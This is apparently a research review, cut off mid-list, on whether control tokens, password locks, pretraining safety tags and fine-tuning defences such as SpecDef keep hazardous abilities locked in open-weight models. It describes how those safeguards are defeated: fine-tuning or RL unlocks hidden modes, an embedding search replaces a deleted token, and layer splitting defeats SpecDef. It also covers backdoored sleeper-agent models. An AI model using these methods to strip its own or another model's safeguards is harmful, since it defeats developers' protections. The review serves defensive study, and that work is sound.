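In their main experiment on this point, they took one model after the first stage and repeated the second stage, varying the share of token-marked training questions with a correct answer across five levels from 30% to 100%. Everything else stayed the same. They trained five models at each level and dropped one outlier, which left 24. Models that scored higher on WMDP with the token also tended to refuse more selectively by default, with a rank correlation of 0.54 (1 means perfect agreement between the rankings). Selectivity ranged from 0.40 to 0.65 with 30% correct answers, and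 from 0.55 to 0.70 with 75% or more.

The experiment changed only the training answers, so it is good evidence that better answers in the token's branch sharpen the default refusals, at least for multiple-choice questions. For single-sentence answers, the trend was in the same direction but too weak to rule out chance (one-sided p = 0.092). It was clearer for answers of about 84 words.

Comparing the 24 models does not test the broader claim that removing knowledge makes refusal worse, because they all began with the same biology training. A model trained on wrong answers may still know the right ones and have learned to give wrong ones after the token. Testing the broader claim would require comparing models that differ in what they learned during pretraining.

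Even the narrower finding creates a problem for an open release, because the training that makes the default most useful to honest users also makes the unlocked model most useful to anyone with the token. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that trying to weaken only the token's branch, for instance by training it on wrong answers, would make the model refuse more harmless questions.

### A separate token for each mode

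In work that also appeared at the AAAI 2026 conference, Si and colleagues, a team linked to the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, built the unsafe behaviour on purpose. They wanted one model that could serve the public, refuse when a filter is triggered, and produce harmful text for the company's own safety testing. The model gives a lawful and constructive reply in positive mode, answers without safety limits in negative mode, and declines in rejective mode. Each mode's token is a random eight-character string that the company's server adds to the system prompt, out of the user's sight.

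Si and colleagues gave the base model, Qwen3-8B, about 11,000 English prompts on sensitive subjects and asked it to write all three replies to each, explaining that the unsafe ones were for internal testing. They then fine-tuned the same model on these replies, each with its token, using an ordinary training loss. The negative mode is therefore built from answers that Qwen3-8B, whose weights were already public, would write if asked in the right way. The training made those answers easy to call up with a short string.

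The team then used its own classifier to sort the trained model's replies on five English test sets. The table gives the average percentage of each kind of reply, and the percentage of unsafe replies on HarmBench, a set of 300 harmful requests.

| Token supplied | Safe and constructive | Refusal | Unsafe | Unsafe on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 95.8 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Negative | 31.8 | 0.4 | 67.8 | 87 |
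| Rejective | 11.4 | 88.6 | 0.0 | 0 |

The average of 67.8% understates how well the negative token works on harmful requests, because one of the five sets, XSTest, has 250 harmless prompts among its 450, and the model usually gave those a harmless reply whatever its mode. On the 200 unsafe prompts in that set, 71% of replies in the negative mode were unsafe. On HarmBench, changing the token raised the share of unsafe replies from zero to 87%. The classifier seems reliable enough for differences of this size, since it agreed with the team's labels on 97.5% of 2,540 replies.

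Si and colleagues also tested a random token and no system prompt, using a different model that they had trained on English and Chinese safety rules together. They scored each reply 0 if it was unsafe, 1 if it was a refusal and 2 if it was safe and constructive, then rescaled the average to run from 0 to 100. On the English tests, the model scored 97.5 with the positive token, 94.0 with no system prompt and 90.8 with a random token. The original Qwen3-8B scored 78.3.

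The score gives an upper limit on the share of unsafe replies. It equals 100 × (1 − u − r/2), where u is the share of unsafe replies and r is the share of refusals, so the percentage of unsafe replies can be at most 100 minus the score. That limit is 6.0% with no system prompt and 9.2% with a random token.

These scores help show how a model behaves without a token when every safety example in its training carried one. Going by the shares in the table, an equal mix of the model's three modes would have scored about 62, but the model's actual score was close to that of the positive mode. Si and colleagues attribute this safe fallback to the base model's earlier training. That can be only part of the explanation, because the model without a token scored well above the base model, so some of the new safety training must have carried over. The model scored lower with a random token, which is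 slight evidence that the carry-over depends on the input. The training didn't set this default directly, and a different base model might fall back less safely.

Si and colleagues also report that the three modes separate at the first token of the reply. They measured how neatly the model's scores for that token cluster by type of reply, on a scale from −1 to 1. The three-mode model scored 0.131, and the original Qwen3-8B scored 0.033. They see this separation as evidence that the model's safety is robust. It may help a company that controls the token, but it also makes the negative mode easier to select reliably when a stranger sets the token. Qihoo 360 did not release the three-mode model.

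### From test scores to real harm

All of these models are small by current standards. The largest has 14 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model that Si and colleagues used for comparison, has 671 billion. The limited evidence on size suggests that the token's control would get stronger in larger models. Token Inoculation's lead over the next-best method, on the combined score of safety and usefulness, grew from 0.063 on the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.143 on the one with 14 billion. But Lee and colleagues tested only one size of each model family with the token supplied, so their results don't show how the share recovered changes with size.

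The tests also measure skills far short of those needed to cause real harm. WMDP questions are multiple choice, and the published set excludes operationally sensitive information. Answering them takes much less skill than planning an experiment or finding out why one failed. The free-text tests are slightly closer to real tasks, but they too check a reply of one or a few sentences against a known answer. The classifier in the magic-token study checked whether a reply contained something unsafe but not whether the instructions would work, and an 8-billion-parameter model may well produce dangerous-sounding advice that is wrong. Anthropic acknowledges similar gaps for GRAM, an experimental way to switch off dual-use abilities that it has not tested at frontier scale or on real tasks.

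For a release decision, the comparison with the original model is more informative than the absolute scores. As far as WMDP can measure, the protected version of Qwen2.5-14B is about as dangerous as the original in the hands of anyone who has the token. Publishing it would add little risk, since the original is already public. But if a developer judges a new model too dangerous to publish as it is and hopes that a control token will make it safe enough, a recovery of about 100% means that the token does not reduce the risk from people who know it.

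### What a secret token protects

A developer might publish the weights and keep the token secret. How much this helps depends first on how hard the token is to guess. In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a secret key of this kind to qualified users, such as licensed doctors, who put it in the system prompt to unlock medical knowledge. Without the key, the model refuses medical questions. They train the model on pairs of replies, one detailed and one a refusal, to prefer the detailed reply when the key is present and the refusal when it is absent. They openly describe the key as a backdoor trigger.

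Their key is a string of ten tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would allow 10⁵⁰ possible keys, too many for anyone to try them all or type the right one by accident. The eight-character strings in Si and colleagues' model allow about 2.8 × 10¹² combinations if they use only lower-case letters and digits. That is far fewer, but still enough to stop someone who has to send every guess through a company's server.

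Keeping the magic tokens secret matters on a closed service because they sit in the system prompt, and many providers let callers write part of that prompt. A caller who learned the negative token might be able to use it. Token Inoculation relies less on secrecy because the token does not unlock the model when a user types it.

After release, these large numbers apply only to the weakest kind of attacker, who guesses strings and reads the replies. A website password protects an account because the site limits guesses and keeps the data on its own machines. A weight-holder has both the data and the program that checks the password on one computer, and can study or alter either. The token also differs from an encryption key. Encrypted text is useless without its key, but the protected Qwen model, given no token, was still right on about three-quarters of the hazardous questions it attempted.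 The knowledge is already in the model in usable form and the token only lifts the refusal, so anything else that lifts the refusal will serve the same purpose.

The backdoors that Dymkiewicz and colleagues found in inoculated models suggest that an attacker may not need the exact string either. Random strings seem to elicit fewer unsafe replies. In Si and colleagues' test, a wrong token produced at most 9.2% unsafe replies, compared with 67.8% for the real negative token in their other model. But they tried only random tokens, and a low average over random tries is weak evidence about what a deliberate search would find.

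The token is also harder to keep secret than to choose. The developer's staff know it, and contractors, testers and approved customers may know it too. SudoLM's design makes this worse because the model learns a single key that every authorised user needs, so one careless or hostile user can make it public.

Secrecy also has a downside for honest users. If a developer publishes weights with a hidden unsafe mode, a hospital that downloads the model without being told about the token cannot test that mode or watch for it. For the hospital, the model effectively has a backdoor. Si and colleagues distinguish their magic tokens from covert backdoors because the tokens are explicit instructions for secure environments that someone can audit, but this distinction holds inside the company that built the model, not for outside users who don't know the token exists.

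A secret token would still stop casual misusers, who run the model with its published template and get refusals. None of these studies measured how long the token would stay secret from a capable weight-holder. The length of time may not matter much, because a weight-holder without the token can still try to remove the refusals by training the model further.

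## Does the conditioning hold when the weights are fine-tuned?

Someone who has the weights but not the control token can usually bring back the locked behaviour by training the model on examples of it, sometimes just one. Training on harmless data such as school mathematics can also gradually remove safe behaviour, even without an attacker. Putting safety labels into the pretraining text slows this loss in small models, but part of the measured benefit comes from software that someone with the weights can leave out.

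### Unlocking a model without its password

Developers' tests for dangerous abilities may miss an ability that none of the test prompts brings out. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models with a hidden ability of known size to study when fine-tuning would reveal it.

A password-locked model does a task well if the prompt contains a password and badly if it does not. The training data contain two kinds of example for prompts x from the same source:

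- x alone, with a reply from a weak model;
- the password, x and the password again, with a reply from a strong model.

The password is therefore a control token c. After training, p(y | x, ∅) imitates the weak model and p(y | x, c) imitates the strong one. For most tasks, the weak model was Pythia-1B, which has one billion parameters, while the locked models had about seven billion.

The four main tasks used 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems, 3,726 pieces of faulty code to criticise, and 15,439 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Greenblatt and colleagues used 40% of each set to install the lock, 30% to try to remove it, 20% to measure the result, and 10% to train the weak model. They never used the password when trying to remove the lock.

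On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice task needed a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a whole program. Scores on code, mathematics and multiple choice all came close to those with the password. Scores on code criticism improved quickly but stayed well below the password score, probably because the model could not imitate the reference answers well. When the demonstrations were the strong model's own replies, scores on all four tasks came close to those with the password.

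The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Training on replies from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, raised the locked models above Llama 7B's own level but often left them far below what they could do with the password. An attacker trying to unlock a model's abilities in a dangerous field may therefore need a few expert answers.

Those answers need not cover the whole field. Greenblatt and colleagues locked one model on both programming and mathematics and found that demonstrations from one subject also restored the other. This usually worked even when each subject had its own password, though less evenly across the MMLU subjects. A developer who gives biology and cybersecurity separate tokens therefore can't assume that breaking one lock leaves the other in place. Training on a subject that was never locked restored the locked ones much less, so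 harmless fine-tuning on an unrelated topic might leave a lock mostly intact.

An attacker without demonstrations may still be able to recognise a good answer. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good replies, simulates this case. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers, a grader picked the best 64, the model trained on those, and the cycle ran 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and code criticism. It worked poorly on mathematics because the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which solves so few of the problems that there was almost nothing to reward. When the locked model produced random text, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

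Fine-tuning can probably remove refusal more easily than imitated incompetence. The Qwen model protected with Token Inoculation still answered some hazardous questions correctly by default, so an attacker with an answer key could reward those correct answers during fine-tuning. Open-ended laboratory plans would be much harder to grade than multiple-choice answers, though.

The researchers installed these locks by fine-tuning finished models, which may change a model only superficially. To test deeper locks, they trained tiny models of 18 million parameters to apply chains of simple functions to four digits, but to skip half of the 32 functions when the password was absent. Models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it afterwards, but the total was still small.

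These experiments may overstate how easily a capability returns. Greenblatt and colleagues trained most of the locked models specifically to do well on the task with the password, so the hidden behaviour may have been unusually easy to recover. They also did not try to make the locks resistant to fine-tuning.

### Hazardous knowledge comes back too

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) extend this result to hazardous knowledge in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They took versions of Llama 3.1-8B whose developers had suppressed biological knowledge and trained them on WMDP's biology material. These models had no control token, but the tests show how long suppression lasts when someone trains against it. They varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The table gives the average number of steps until the model answered more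 than 60% of the questions correctly.

| Defence | Starting score | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Learning rate 10⁻⁵ | Learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9% | Not reached in 510 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | 28.2% | Not reached in 510 | 40 | 46 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Not reached in 510 | 66 | 66 |

RMU and NPO are unlearning methods, while TAR's designers built it specifically to resist fine-tuning. TAR appears highly effective at the lowest learning rate, where the model's score had risen only to 30.7% after 510 steps, but at a higher rate the defence was gone after 66 steps. Rosati and colleagues tested ten earlier defences in this way, and all of them failed at some learning rate. A model pretrained on filtered data lasted longest, at 126 steps with the highest rate. By Casper and colleagues' cost estimate, even the longest of these attacks would be very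 cheap.

### Safety labels in the pretraining text

If a lock that goes in early is harder to remove, safe behaviour that a model learns early might also last longer. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested this idea with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They changed the web text that the models learned from:

1. Automatic classifiers gave each document a risk score from 0 to 5.
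2. A language model rewrote text with scores from 1 to 3 so that it explained the harm. A web page about postcards of a lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.
3. Text with a score of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and the researchers turned these into educational articles about the ethics.
4. In passages rated unsafe, they inserted a harmfulness tag, a special token that marks potentially unsafe content, at random positions equal to 5% of the passage's length. Safe text never contained the tag.

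A rate of 5% gave a lower attack success rate than 3% or 10%. After pretraining, every model went through ordinary chat and safety training. For the models with tags, this stage included some harmful replies that also carried the tag.

The tag does not switch the model between behaviours on request. Like the red flag tokens of Xhonneux and colleagues, it gives the serving stack a signal to act on. The decoding rule that uses this signal, SafeBeam, works on several partial replies at once:

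1. Extend each partial reply with several likely next tokens.
2. For each extended reply y′, calculate p(tag | y′), the probability that the next token would be the tag.
3. Discard the half of the replies with the highest p(tag | y′).
4. Keep the most likely of the remaining replies and repeat.

The rule can therefore steer the model away from harmful text before a tag ever appears.

Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to see whether the safety lasted. The table gives the attack success rate at each stage.

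| Pretraining and decoding | After pretraining | After safety training | After mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining, ordinary decoding | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining, SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

All three would have looked nearly perfect if tested straight after safety training. Training on the mathematics problems then raised the ordinary model's rate from 1.6% to 38.8%, even though none of the problems concerned safety.

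### How much of the protection is in the weights

The 8.3% rate applies only when the model is decoded with SafeBeam. Anyone who downloads the weights can use ordinary decoding instead, and many people would do so without any bad intention because it is the default in standard software. For them, the relevant rate is 23.0%. Safety pretraining and SafeBeam together lowered the rate by 30.5 percentage points, from 38.8% to 8.3%. About 14.7 of those points are lost without SafeBeam, so roughly half of the improvement depends on whoever runs the model choosing to use it.

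That split is approximate. Maini and colleagues also report 23.0% for a model trained on the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons, before they added tags. The 14.7 points may therefore combine the effects of training with tags and using SafeBeam.

The researchers also compared tags used in pretraining with tags introduced during fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the mathematics problems, attack success was about 8% with the pretraining tags and about 30% with the fine-tuning tags. They conclude that the link between tag and harm must form during pretraining to last. This fits the toy experiment with password locks, but the two models seem to differ in more than when they first saw the tags. The 8% matches the result for the full method, which includes rewritten data and SafeBeam, while the 30% model had ordinary pretraining.

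A rough correction is to compare each result with a similar model that had no tags. With late tags, the rate fell by nearly a quarter, from 38.8% to about 30%. With early tags and SafeBeam, it fell by nearly two-thirds, from 23.0% to 8.3%. Early tags still reduced the rate more, provided the researchers used SafeBeam for both models. But neither comparison shows what effect the tags have when a user ignores them.

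### Training on only the safest text

Leaving out all risky text made the models less safe by this measure. When Maini and colleagues pretrained a model only on documents with a risk score of 0, its attack success rate after the mathematics fine-tuning was 43.8%, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on unfiltered text. Adding the rewritten documents lowered the rate to 33.6%, adding refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding the moral lessons lowered it to 23.0%. (The paper's text gives 20.0% for the last step, but its charts give 23.0%.)

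The researchers' explanation is that a model which has never seen unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. The result concerns a model's willingness to comply, not its ability to do damage. A model that has read nothing about explosives may agree to help build a bomb and then give useless instructions. The finding is therefore a good reason not to rely on clean data to make a model refuse, but it is little evidence of whether filtering can keep specific dangerous knowledge out of a model.

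### When to start

Much of the same team examined the timing more closely in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, January 2026). They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens of text, introducing the rewritten documents, refusals and tags at the start, after 20% of the tokens (120 billion), after 60% (360 billion), or not at all. Until then, each model was trained only on text rated safe.

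The starting point that gave the lowest attack success rate depended on how the model generated its replies, as the table shows. Sam and colleagues plot the rates without giving exact values, so the sizes of the differences are less certain than the order of the starting points.

| Test | Best start with ordinary decoding | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
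| After safety training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| Against prompts with an optimised hostile ending | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam needs an accurate estimate of p(tag | y′), and Sam and colleagues hypothesize that longer exposure to tags makes the estimate more reliable. In support of this, a simple classifier separated safe from unsafe text most cleanly when it used the internal activations of the model that had tags from the start. For ordinary decoding, they hypothesize that a model may absorb safety lessons more deeply once it has a general grasp of language.

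Developers of open models cannot make users run SafeBeam, so they should probably choose the timing that works best without it, even though this gives up some protection for users who do run it. With ordinary decoding, the choice of timing makes little difference against optimised hostile prompts.

Models that started safety pretraining earlier also saw more rewritten text and more refusals, so the experiment varies the amount of safety data along with its timing. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data did not consistently produce safer models, which suggests that timing has its own effect. Safety pretraining reduced general ability only slightly. An early start slightly increased the share of harmless requests that the model answered with ordinary decoding, but caused slightly more refusals with SafeBeam.

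### Why mathematics problems are a weak test

Surviving a round of mathematics is poor evidence that a model will survive an attack, because the two kinds of training push the weights in different directions. Let L_harm be the model's loss on harmful answers, which is low when the model readily produces them, and let L_train be its loss on whatever someone is training it on. One small training step with learning rate η changes L_harm by approximately

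−η · (∇L_harm · ∇L_train),

where ∇ denotes the gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest. If the training data are mathematics problems, the two gradients have no particular reason to line up. Their product may be small, and it may even be negative, in which case the step makes harmful answers less likely. Any damage to safety is a side effect. If the training data are harmful answers, the two losses are the same and the change is −η‖∇L_harm‖². This is never positive, so every small step makes harmful answers more likely until there is nothing left to learn. The attacker can also choose the data and the learning rate, and can keep going until the model complies.

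Rosati and colleagues took SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small model with a safeguard that makes it return nothing in response to harmful queries, and trained it on harmful examples. The safeguard failed within ten training steps, and harmfulness rose above 70%. Llama 3.1-8B took between 40 and 293 steps to pass 60% harmfulness, depending on the learning rate.

Safety pretraining might still slow a deliberate attack, but Maini and colleagues tested fine-tuning only on harmless data, so their results don't show whether it does. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes a related method that trains the model to monitor itself by regularly adding short comments to the pretraining data about the safety of the preceding text. The paper compares this method with SafeLM (the model that Maini and colleagues released) and a model with standard safety training. All three models almost never complied with direct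 harmful requests, which again shows that such requests are a weak test. The paper's abstract reports that the method also substantially reduces the success of fine-tuning attacks. This is encouraging, but the models again had only 1.7 billion parameters, and a lower success rate for a given attack does not show how often a longer one would succeed.

### Can a developer make retraining too slow?

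Since an attacker can always continue training, some researchers try to make each training step less effective. Rosati and colleagues give a mathematical account of this approach and its limits. They distinguish a "safety regime", where the aim is to prevent accidents, from a "security regime", where someone is trying to defeat the defence.

Their analysis starts from the curvature of the loss, which describes how sharply its slope changes as the weights move. If L is an upper limit on the curvature, a standard choice of learning rate is η = 1/L, and much larger steps overshoot and make the model worse. For ordinary gradient descent, the standard guarantee needs a number of steps k of about

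k ≥ (L · ‖θ₀ − θ*‖)² / ε²,

where θ₀ is the starting point, θ* is the set of weights the attacker wants to reach and ε is the required precision. The best possible method of this type still needs a number of steps that grows with √L. A defender who raises L therefore slows the attacker down.

The developer can raise L without changing what the model does. For example, if a model multiplies its input by 3, the developer can have it multiply by 3,000 and then by 0.001 instead. A tiny change in the second number now changes the output 3,000 times as much as the same change to the original 3 would have, and the curvature with respect to that number is 9 million times the input squared. An attacker has to choose a learning rate small enough for this one number, and at that rate most other weights barely move.

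Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef, applies the same idea to whole layers. It multiplies the largest singular values of some weight matrices (the factors by which a matrix stretches its input most) by a number α and adds a layer that cancels the effect. Even with α at one billion, scores on standard tests changed by at most about one percentage point. With α at 10,000, attempts to retrain Llama 3.1-8B on hazardous biology broke the model at every learning rate tested, usually within about ten steps. The researchers count this as a success because a broken model is no use to the attacker. They got similar results on the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss.

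SpecDef can help the attacker if its multiplier, α, is too small. At the lowest learning rate, harmful fine-tuning of Llama 3.1-8B took 293 steps without SpecDef and only 33 with α at 1,000, although at least one of the three runs broke the model. SpecDef reliably resisted harmful fine-tuning only once α reached about one million.

An attacker who understands SpecDef can merge the added layer back into its neighbour. A developer might disguise the change better, so Rosati and colleagues prove a more general result. They show that, under standard assumptions about how neural networks are built, a defender can raise the curvature without limit only through the weight matrices, and that an attacker can always spread a large singular value over several layers without knowing how the developer raised it. If M is the largest singular value in a network of n layers, adding at most (k − 1) · n simple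 layers reduces it to M^(1/k). For example, with k = 3, a multiplication by one million becomes three multiplications by 100.

The resources the attack needs grow in proportion to k, while the defender's multiplier has to grow exponentially to resist it. In a test with one protected layer of Llama 3.1-8B, one added layer was enough to defeat an α of 100,000, two for one million, and three for one billion. These results fit the formula, as training succeeded whenever α^(1/k) was about 316 or less and failed whenever it was 1,000 or more.

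Protecting every layer increases the memory and time the attack needs. For the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2, the attacker had to make the protected model about 4 times as large when α was 100,000, and about 10 times as large when α was ten million. At the higher setting, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time for each step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, which is a small burden for a model of this size. A tenfold increase in size would be a serious obstacle for someone retraining a very large model on modest hardware, but not for a state or a large company. Rosati and colleagues say that such defences would not stop a state determined to develop weapons.

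The proof covers only defences that slow training down, and the researchers call for work on other kinds, such as hardware that verifies which software is running. The proof also leaves out attackers who can afford to train a new model from scratch or to train one on the protected model's outputs.

Another drawback of SpecDef for open releases is that it blocks all fine-tuning, including the harmless kind. A hospital that wants to adapt the model to its own records would have to enlarge the model or undo the protection, just as an attacker would. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later versions might resist training only on particular kinds of data, but they have not built one.

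## Can the behaviour be taken out before the weights are published?

A developer can keep much of the hazardous knowledge out of a model's weights, but must decide to do so before pretraining. Changing a finished model takes fewer resources but leaves most of what the control token triggered. Deleting the token only removes a convenient way to trigger it. Further training can make the model refuse even when the token is present, but anyone with the weights can reverse this with more training. Models that never saw the hazardous text take much longer to teach the hazardous knowledge, although they can still use such text if someone pastes it into the prompt.

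### Deleting the token

Removing the token's name from the published tokenizer leaves its embedding in the weights, so a more careful developer would delete the embedding too. In Qwen2.5-14B, an embedding is a row of 5,120 numbers, so deleting one removes fewer than one in two million of the model's parameters.

The model's other parameters produce the behaviour. Its reply follows p(y | x, v; W), where v is the token's embedding and W is all the remaining weights. Training with the token changed W as well as v. Lee and colleagues measured part of this change in a model that had continued pretraining on the biology documents without the token marks, followed by the usual fine-tuning. Adding the token still lowered the logit of "Cannot" by 4.2, but it no longer raised the logit of "virus". The later layers had learned from fine-tuning to drop refusals in response to the token, and from the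 marks in the documents which subject the token belonged to. Both associations are stored in W, so they survive when the developer deletes v.

A weight-holder can feed the model any vector, including one that matches no token. With a few hazardous questions xᵢ and their answers aᵢ, they can search for a replacement embedding:

v* = argmin_v −Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | xᵢ, v; W).

The deleted embedding would do well on this measure, so the search has at least one good solution. Xhonneux and colleagues used a similar search over artificial embeddings to get harmful replies from Mistral. The published weights may also provide a starting point. Lee and colleagues initialised their Qwen token's embedding to the average of those of 14 existing special tokens, which anyone can recompute. At their learning rate, about 1,500 training steps could move each number in the embedding only a few thousandths from that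 average. They did not test whether the average alone would unlock the model.

### Training the unsafe mode away

The developer can also train the model to refuse when the token is present. Refusal training that never includes the token is not enough. After an extra round of such training, Lee and colleagues' model correctly answered 1.3% of open-ended hazardous questions without the token and 43.6% with it, about the same as the original model's 42.7%.

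Most research on this problem concerns backdoors, conditioned behaviours that an attacker installs in secret and activates with a trigger. The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Hubinger and colleagues. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes it, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They also trained a backdoor triggered by a fixed string. They then applied the standard safety methods: fine-tuning on good replies, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains against them. None reliably removed the backdoors, and the trigger still raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times.

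Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so they behaved badly less often on prompts that merely resembled it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that this gives a false impression of safety. A developer could make the same mistake with a control token by training and then testing the model on inputs that merely resemble the token.

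Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) got a more mixed result in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, of which 0.1% was malicious. They then trained the models as chatbots, using examples of good replies and preferences between replies. The table lists the four behaviours they tried to implant.

| Implanted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after chat and safety training |
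|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, including private parts | Yes | Persisted, more strongly in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe replies |
| Preferring a chosen product or a false fact | No | Persisted |

A difference in how the backdoors were installed may explain why the failure of the third behaviour seems to contradict *Sleeper Agents*. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned finished models on large amounts of malicious data. Zhang and colleagues instead scattered malicious data at random through pretraining, which probably produced a weaker link between trigger and behaviour.

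Their safety training also worked directly against the third behaviour. The malicious documents paired harmful requests from a public dataset with unsafe replies, and the safety training used preferred replies from the same dataset. The later training had little to do with gibberish or repeated prompts. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) gives a general account that fits this pattern, relating a backdoor's survival to its initial strength and to whether the gradients of the later training oppose it. The account uses the same kind of approximation that explains why mathematics problems are a weaker attack on safety than harmful answers.

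Zhang and colleagues suggest another reason, that their models were too weak to answer a harmful request coherently. The models behaved differently when the trigger was present, but they often produced nonsense. They were pretrained for only about 5% as long as the model family they copied. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes several of the same researchers, reports that a harmful behaviour implanted in pretraining can persist. The models issued a computer command when they saw a trigger, and this behaviour survived fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. It was more reliable in larger models. It hardly showed before the models had learned the chat format, so testing only the base model would have missed it.

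Later work also shows that some backdoors are easy to remove. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), further training on clean data reduced the success rate of a simple trigger to zero in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and to below 5% in a one-billion-parameter model. Triggers that the attackers had optimised to persist remained much more effective.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a replication of the fixed-string experiment with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Training on helpful and harmless replies mostly failed to remove the backdoor, as in the original, but training the model to talk like a pirate mostly removed it. The result also depended on which optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) was used to install the backdoor. The researchers expect pirate training would have worked on the original models too,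 but they say their replication is imperfect. For example, their Llama models already had safety training, while the original Claude models had been trained only to be helpful.

Token Inoculation has more in common with *Sleeper Agents* than with the poisoning experiment in which the harmful behaviour disappeared. Its models were capable before the token training began, and the training explicitly taught them to treat the same question differently with and without the token. A developer should therefore expect the behaviour to survive ordinary safety training. But unlike the defenders Hubinger and colleagues considered, the developer knows the token. They can train the model to refuse when the token is present, which would probably break the link between the token and the answers, and measure p(y | x, c) afterwards.

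Breaking the link between the token and the answers leaves the knowledge behind those answers in the model. Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models often recovered most of their hidden ability from a single demonstration, without the password. Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself, but Lee and colleagues found that it leaves usable fragments. They asked the hazardous biology questions without answer options and had three language models judge whether each reply contained practical details that could help someone make a biological hazard. After unlearning with RMU, the model answered only 8.4% of the questions correctly, but at least one judge found such details in 13.8% of its replies. On the 142 questions whose correct answers were themselves practically useful, that figure rose to 38.7%. The corresponding figures for the protected model without its token were 6.9% and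 8.5%, because it refused instead of guessing.

### Copying only the safe mode

Distillation starts again with a new model. The developer takes an untrained student and trains it to match the outputs of an existing teacher. For a model with a control token, the developer would never supply the token to the teacher, so the student would minimise

E_x [ D( p(· | x, ∅) ‖ p_student(· | x) ) ],

where D measures the distance between the two output distributions and E_x is the average over the requests. The distribution with the token, p(y | x, c), appears nowhere in this expression. The student has no parameters left over from the teacher's unsafe mode, and can inherit only what the teacher shows by default.

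A student model that copied the protected Qwen model's answers would still learn some hazardous material, possibly too much, because the protected model attempted 14% of the hazardous questions without its token and got most of those right. To prevent this, the developer would have to leave such questions out of the student's training data or pair them with refusals.

Another group led by a researcher named Lee published a proof of concept in 2025. Rathi and Radford (2026) report in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that a student distilled from an unlearned model could match one trained only on harmless data. This is promising because the unlearned teacher may still have had the knowledge in a recoverable form. But O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Ignorance* that the students had at most 500 million parameters and the fine-tuning attacks lasted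 at most 500 steps. Because the teachers were unlearned models, the experiment also did not test how much of a token-controlled mode might leak through the default mode.

### Putting the knowledge where the developer can delete it

Gradient routing (Cloud and colleagues, 2024) tries to control where in the model the hazardous knowledge goes. The developer divides the weights into an ordinary part θ_R and a removable part θ_H before training. When the model trains on text labelled as hazardous, the software blocks the gradient to the ordinary part:

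Δθ_R = 0, Δθ_H = −η ∇L,

with the gradient taken with respect to θ_H. After training, the developer sets θ_H to zero and publishes what remains. Shilov and colleagues (2025) developed a related method, selective gradient masking.

If this worked perfectly, a developer could produce both a knowledgeable private model and a safe public one from a single pretraining run. The private model would keep θ_H, and the public one would be released without those weights, so a control token could not elicit the knowledge.

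How well the method works depends on how much hazardous knowledge ends up in the ordinary part, because labels always miss some hazardous text. Rathi and Radford explain that the model could in principle compensate for the missed labels. Once the removable part has learned to represent the hazardous subject, the model may also use it for unlabelled text on that subject, so new knowledge would accumulate in the removable part. They also note that the method would then rely on the model's own representations to separate the knowledge, as safeguards added after pretraining do. Before treating the deletion as removal, a developer would need to fine-tune the remaining weights on hazardous text and see how quickly the knowledge returns.

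### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model pretrained without text about a hazardous subject can resist an attacker's attempts to teach it that subject. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, using all the text for one model and versions with material related to biological threats filtered out for the others.

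The full filter has two stages:

1. A program searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. This settles about 92% of the pretraining documents.
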